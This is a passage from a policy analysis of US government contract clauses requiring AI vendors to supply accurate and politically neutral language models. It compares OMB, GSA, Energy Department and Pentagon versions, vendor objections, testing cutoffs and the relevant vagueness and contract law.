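These are mostly duties to disclose, and they are workable. An official can easily check whether a vendor supplied its paired-prompt results. But OMB set no pass mark, so two agencies could read the same report of 94% even-handedness and reach opposite decisions. The missing definitions also matter for enforcement. OMB wants agencies to treat the requirements as material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct "identified cases of noncompliance", but a list of required documents doesn't help anyone identify those cases.

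OMB recognised that the right standard depends on what the model is used for, noting in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, so a longer contract may outlast the guidance it was based on.

### GSA's two drafts

The General Services Administration's first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in March 2026, required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles. It restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion that OMB had dropped, and left out the order's exception for judgements that a user prompts or can readily see. A developer that deliberately trained its model to write partisan speeches on request might therefore have broken the draft clause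 while obeying the order.

"Commercial efforts" sounds like a duty to try, but under the draft a vendor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency ended the contract for "failure to comply with the Unbiased AI Principles". If a vendor tested its model thoroughly and the model still leaned left, the vendor could argue that it had made the efforts it promised, and the agency could reply that the model did not comply. The draft gave vendors no time to fix a failure before termination and set no limit on the costs.

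GSA also reserved the right to test systems at any time with its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chose. It did not have to reveal its questions or methods. Some secrecy makes sense, as it did for Forum AI's test, but an examiner can keep the questions secret and still publish the marking rules. Driving examiners, for example, can keep the route secret even though candidates know that going through a red light will fail them.

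On June 17, GSA published a revised draft for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which added some protection for vendors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that vendors would owe decommissioning costs only after receiving specific written notice and failing to fix the problem. The agency would have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding, and the contracting officer would cap the costs at a percentage of the contract's value. The reference to diversity, equity and inclusion was gone again.

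The main duty became stricter, however. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, call this the one area where the June draft demanded more than its predecessor. GSA deleted "commercial efforts", so contractors simply had to "ensure" compliance. It also listed ways a vendor might embed partisan judgements, including selecting training data, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and writing system prompts. Vendors could tell from this list that a system prompt might break the rule, but not which judgements counted as partisan.

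### The final clause

GSA released the final wording at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", which lets officials depart from GSA's regulations before the formal rulemaking that is supposed to follow. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles".

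Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to respond to requests for facts or analysis and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". In June the model itself had to be "truthful" when responding to such requests. The main sentence no longer includes that word but keeps "objectivity", which is still undefined.

The sentence ends with a requirement to "acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also applies to this requirement. If it doesn't, one overconfident answer could be a breach. A vendor would argue that the whole sentence concerns how it designs the model. That is probably the better reading, but putting the requirement in a separate sentence would have prevented the dispute.

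A vendor no longer promises a neutral model, but an agency can still stop using a model because it failed a neutrality test. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend a model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance issues. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in a model's answers.

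This is less contradictory than it looks, because a customer can stop using a product without claiming the supplier broke a promise. A halt in use could still be expensive for a vendor that charges by use. If an agency goes further and terminates for cause, GSA has capped the vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order's value, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

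"Unsolicited ideological content" is a slightly better phrase than "ideological dogmas" because it excludes opinions the user asked for. Suppose an official asks for a history of the minimum wage and the model adds a paragraph urging Congress to raise it. That paragraph is plainly unsolicited, and most people would call it ideological. But if the model instead adds an accurate sentence about poverty falling after a past increase, graders may disagree about whether it is useful context or advocacy.

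GSA can write a more exact test, as its new definition of "government usage context" shows. The term covers information that exists because the government used the AI, if that information reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A lawyer can check a particular record against each condition. Will notes that the definition resembles a proposal from Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists it with several other notable changes to the definitions, including three that distinguish kinds of open AI. None of the listed changes concerns bias, objectivity or ideological content.

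### Two departments write their own terms

The Department of Energy had already tried to define neutrality in May 2026. Under the clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a system breaks the rule if, "in its default behavior", it "systematically" favours or disfavours a party, an ideology or a viewpoint. The word "systematically" means the agency needs a pattern and not just one lopsided answer, and "default" means it can't count answers to users who asked for a particular perspective.

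The clause combines all three kinds of duty, covering results, effort and disclosure. Vendors must ensure that default answers don't promote or disadvantage any side, use reasonably designed processes to promote factual answers, and document known weaknesses. They must also run bias tests on question sets that the government defines, including paired prompts where feasible, so they know what the tests involve. If a vendor materially fails to comply, the department can issue a written notice and set a period for correcting the problem. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or seek to terminate the contract.

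This is the most exact of the six versions, but it has a serious flaw because the same clause requires both neutrality and accuracy, which can conflict. A model that says vaccines don't cause autism is accurate, but it disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. A sensible official would surely put accuracy first, but the wording does not rank the two. Requiring neutrality only on disputed questions of value would remove most of the conflict. There is also no pass mark for neutrality, although the Department of Energy wants its officials to include minimum accuracy thresholds when they invite bids.

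The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, the day after GSA's final clause took effect. According to Harper, it contains three templates: a form on which officials choose how much transparency to require, text telling bidders which documents to provide, and language for the contract itself. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but each part of the military may adapt the wording to what it is buying. The guidance also suggests that contracts define key terms. That is good advice, but it leaves the hardest task, writing those definitions, to individual contracting offices. If the Army and the Navy define neutrality differently, a vendor selling one model to both will have to satisfy both definitions.

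Despite GSA's retreat, OMB's memo still requires agencies to address both principles in their contracts for language models, so an agency that uses GSA's clause presumably has to add its own neutrality term.

| Version | Main duty | Wording on neutrality | How the government checks | If the vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Disclosure | Repeats the order without its DEI example | Vendor's documents and test results | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct violations |
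| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" | No dogmas "such as" DEI, no intentional partisan judgements | Undisclosed benchmarks | Suspension, or termination with uncapped costs |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | Result, effort and disclosure | No systematic favouring by default | Bias tests on question sets the government defines | Notice and time to correct, then withheld payment or termination |
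| GSA draft, June 2026 | Result ("ensure") | Same bans without DEI, plus a list of methods | Benchmarks it reveals only to support an adverse action | Written notice, then costs up to a cap set in each contract |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Ban removed, tests for "unsolicited ideological content" kept | Automated assessments | Suspension at any time, or costs up to 25% of the order |
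| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | Mostly disclosure | Each office adapts the principles | Vendor's documents | Depends on the contract |

### What vendors and civil liberties groups objected to

Many contractors thought GSA was asking for the impossible. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that every model sometimes makes things up, so an absolute duty to be truthful would punish vendors for a property of the technology. An article in Lawfare objected more broadly to OMB's memo, on the grounds that language models have "no mechanism" for determining whether something is factual.

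The Lawfare objection matters less than it seems to, because an agency can check a model's claims even if the model has no concept of truth, just as a buyer can check a thermometer's readings. The contractors' objection is a good argument against requiring zero errors, but a contract can allow for some. Suppose a vendor promises that no more than 2% of its model's checkable claims will be false, and the agency checks 500 independent claims. A model with an error rate of exactly 2% would make 10 errors on average, but by chance it would make more than 10 in about 42% of tests, so failing every model with more than 10 would be unfair. If the agency fails only models with more than 15 errors, the 2% model fails about 5% of the time, while a model with a 5% error rate fails about 98% of the time. The parties need to agree on the error rate, the sample size and the cutoff, which are ordinary terms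 in contracts for manufactured parts.

The same method works less well for neutrality, because the failure rate depends heavily on the judge. The same answers could pass or fail a 5% limit depending on which of the three AI judges in Amayuelas and colleagues' study scored them, so the contract would also have to name the judge and its instructions.

Contractors also complained that they don't control the models they sell. A firm that builds a benefits chatbot on another company's model can write the system prompt, but it usually can't inspect the training data. The June draft let such a firm show due diligence by passing the requirements on to the developer or by getting a signed statement that the developer had met them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that the big developers sell on standard terms and don't accept such requirements or sign such statements.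 It wanted contractors to be liable only for faults connected with their own actions or omissions. That seems a fair way to decide who pays, but it doesn't justify keeping a faulty chatbot in service, because the agency has the same problem whoever caused it.

The June draft prohibited only the intentional embedding of partisan judgements, but GSA never explained whether a developer that knew about a political lean without aiming for it would be in breach. For example, a developer might learn that its data contain far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents and keep them because they are well written. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group that represents small developers, had a broader objection to the word "intentionally". It argued that the draft would put virtually every model in breach, because all developers choose their training data deliberately. This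 overstates the problem, because a developer can choose data deliberately without trying to promote a party, just as a librarian can when choosing books.

The trade group's objection to the undisclosed tests was stronger. A vendor could spend heavily on a reasonable interpretation of the principles and then lose its contract because the government had a different one. The tests could also change with a new administration, or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated. The Association for Competitive Technology cited the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that this could happen, though that dispute was about limits on military uses of Anthropic's model, not political bias. It asked GSA to provide a general description of the tests at signing, to leave that description unchanged afterward, and to allow a reasonable period to correct faults. The contractors'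 coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. Neither request would have required GSA to reveal any test questions.

EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn, in urging GSA to remove the principles as "ill-defined". The groups credited GSA with improvements elsewhere, such as dropping a provision that would have required systems to produce answers for "all lawful purposes".

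GSA's final clause gave each camp part of what it wanted. It requires only reasonable efforts to be accurate, and it drops most of the neutrality language. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was using feedback to "clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability". That explains the weaker accuracy requirement but not why GSA kept the tests for ideological content. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some of the earlier commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

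### Why the law tolerates vague purchasing rules

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague. The Supreme Court gave the main reasons in Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972): people need fair warning of what a law forbids, and officials need standards that keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily. The Court does not expect perfect clarity, and in that case it upheld a ban on noise that disrupted schools. But in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012), it set aside findings against broadcasters over isolated swearwords and brief nudity, because the FCC had not given them fair notice that such material would break its rules.

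The government can use less precise standards when it spends money than when it punishes people. In National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998), artists challenged a law that required officials awarding grants to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs. The Court accepted that such language might be too vague in a criminal law, but held that when the government acts as a patron, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe". It reasoned that a stricter rule would also prevent the government from awarding scholarships for "excellence".

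The reasoning about arts funding carries over fairly well to buying software, though the two are different. A vendor doesn't face prison for selling a biased chatbot, and it can decline to bid if it finds the terms too vague. A challenge to the word "objectivity" would therefore probably fail if an agency had used it only to choose between bids. The government's argument is weaker when an agency makes a vendor pay for decommissioning or hurts the vendor's record with other agencies, because those consequences look more like penalties, although the vendor still agreed to the terms.

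The First Amendment also limits how an agency can use a vague bias clause. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), the Supreme Court held that the amendment can protect a contractor from losing a government contract in retaliation for criticising officials. An agency could not lawfully use the clause as a pretext for punishing a company whose executives had criticised the president, although the company might struggle to prove the motive.

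A vendor has better protection under contract law. If an agency terminates a contract for default, the vendor can appeal, and the agency has to prove the default. Courts also tend to interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, which here would be the government. But federal contractors are supposed to ask about obvious ambiguities before they bid, and after two rounds of public comments about what "neutral" and "ideological" meant, a vendor could hardly claim it hadn't noticed the problem.

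If the agency can't prove that the vendor defaulted, the termination normally counts as one for the government's convenience. Federal agencies can end almost any contract this way without showing that the vendor did anything wrong, as long as they pay for the completed work and certain other costs. A vague criterion therefore rarely forces an agency to keep a model it no longer wants. It mostly affects who pays and whether the vendor has a default on its record.

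### More exact, or only less demanding?

A precise criterion would produce consistent verdicts, measure what it is meant to measure, let vendors know the rules in advance and avoid assuming one side's view. The table shows how each version does on these tests, except the Pentagon's, whose results would depend on the contract.

| Version | Consistent verdicts | Measures the right thing | Known in advance | Avoids taking a side |
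|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | For documents, but not for neutrality | Partly, since documents describe tests without setting a standard | Mostly | In its wording |
| GSA draft, March | Unlikely | Outsiders could not check | No | No, since DEI is its only example of a dogma |
| Energy clause | More likely, because it requires a pattern | Partly, since it could penalise accurate answers | Mostly, but with no pass mark for neutrality | In its wording |
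| GSA draft, June | Unlikely | Vendors could check only after an adverse finding | No | In its wording |
| GSA final clause | Often for accuracy, rarely for ideological content | Plausibly for accuracy, unclear for ideological content | The duty, but not everything the government may test | In its wording |

GSA made its wording more even-handed by dropping the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but a benchmark could still consist mainly of questions about race and gender on which officials expect models to lean left. Nobody outside the government could detect this without seeing the questions, or at least a count of them by topic.

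Drafters can make a vague duty clearer by defining it, lowering it or deleting it, and GSA mostly did the last two. If a model invented one statistic in a long briefing, the vendor would be in breach on a literal reading of the June draft, because the model had not been truthful. Under the final clause, the vendor would be in breach only if it had not made reasonable efforts to prevent such errors. This standard is less demanding but easier to judge fairly. "Reasonable" is also vague, but courts have long used it, and an agency can compare the vendor's testing and error rate with those of its competitors, much as Evans and colleagues proposed for negligent falsehoods. Chinese regulators softened their accuracy rules in a similar way.

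A model might consistently write better essays against school vouchers than for them. Under either draft, the vendor and the agency could have argued at length over whether this was manipulation in favour of an ideological dogma. Under the final clause, the essays probably don't breach the main duty, because a request for a persuasive essay is not a request for facts or analysis. The vendor's position is clearer only because the duty no longer seems to cover such essays. GSA has not explained neutrality any better. If the same essays count against the model in a bias test, the agency can still suspend it, and the vendor knows no more than before about how the test defines bias.

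The remedies did become more exact. Vendors' decommissioning costs were unlimited in March, capped at a percentage left blank in June, and capped at 25% in October, so vendors can now estimate their maximum decommissioning loss before they bid. The Energy Department's clause, though flawed, suggests that GSA could have given the neutrality standard similar attention. Requiring a systematic pattern in default answers to find a violation would have resolved several of the vendors' questions while keeping the standard's aim.

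### Enforcement so far

Neither Will's report on the final clause nor Harper's on the Pentagon guidance mentions a vendor that has lost a contract or paid costs for violating the principles. By early December 2026, GSA's clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks. GSA planned to include it in the November 6 update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

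Enforcement might eventually make the wording more precise, as the FCC's rulings did for the Fairness Doctrine, but contract disputes are less likely to do so. An agency normally sends a notice of breach privately. If the vendor responds by rewriting its system prompt, other vendors may never learn which answers caused the complaint or which fix the agency accepted. They would usually get a public explanation only if a vendor appealed to a court or a contract appeals board, and a company that wants more federal work has good reason to change its model quietly instead.
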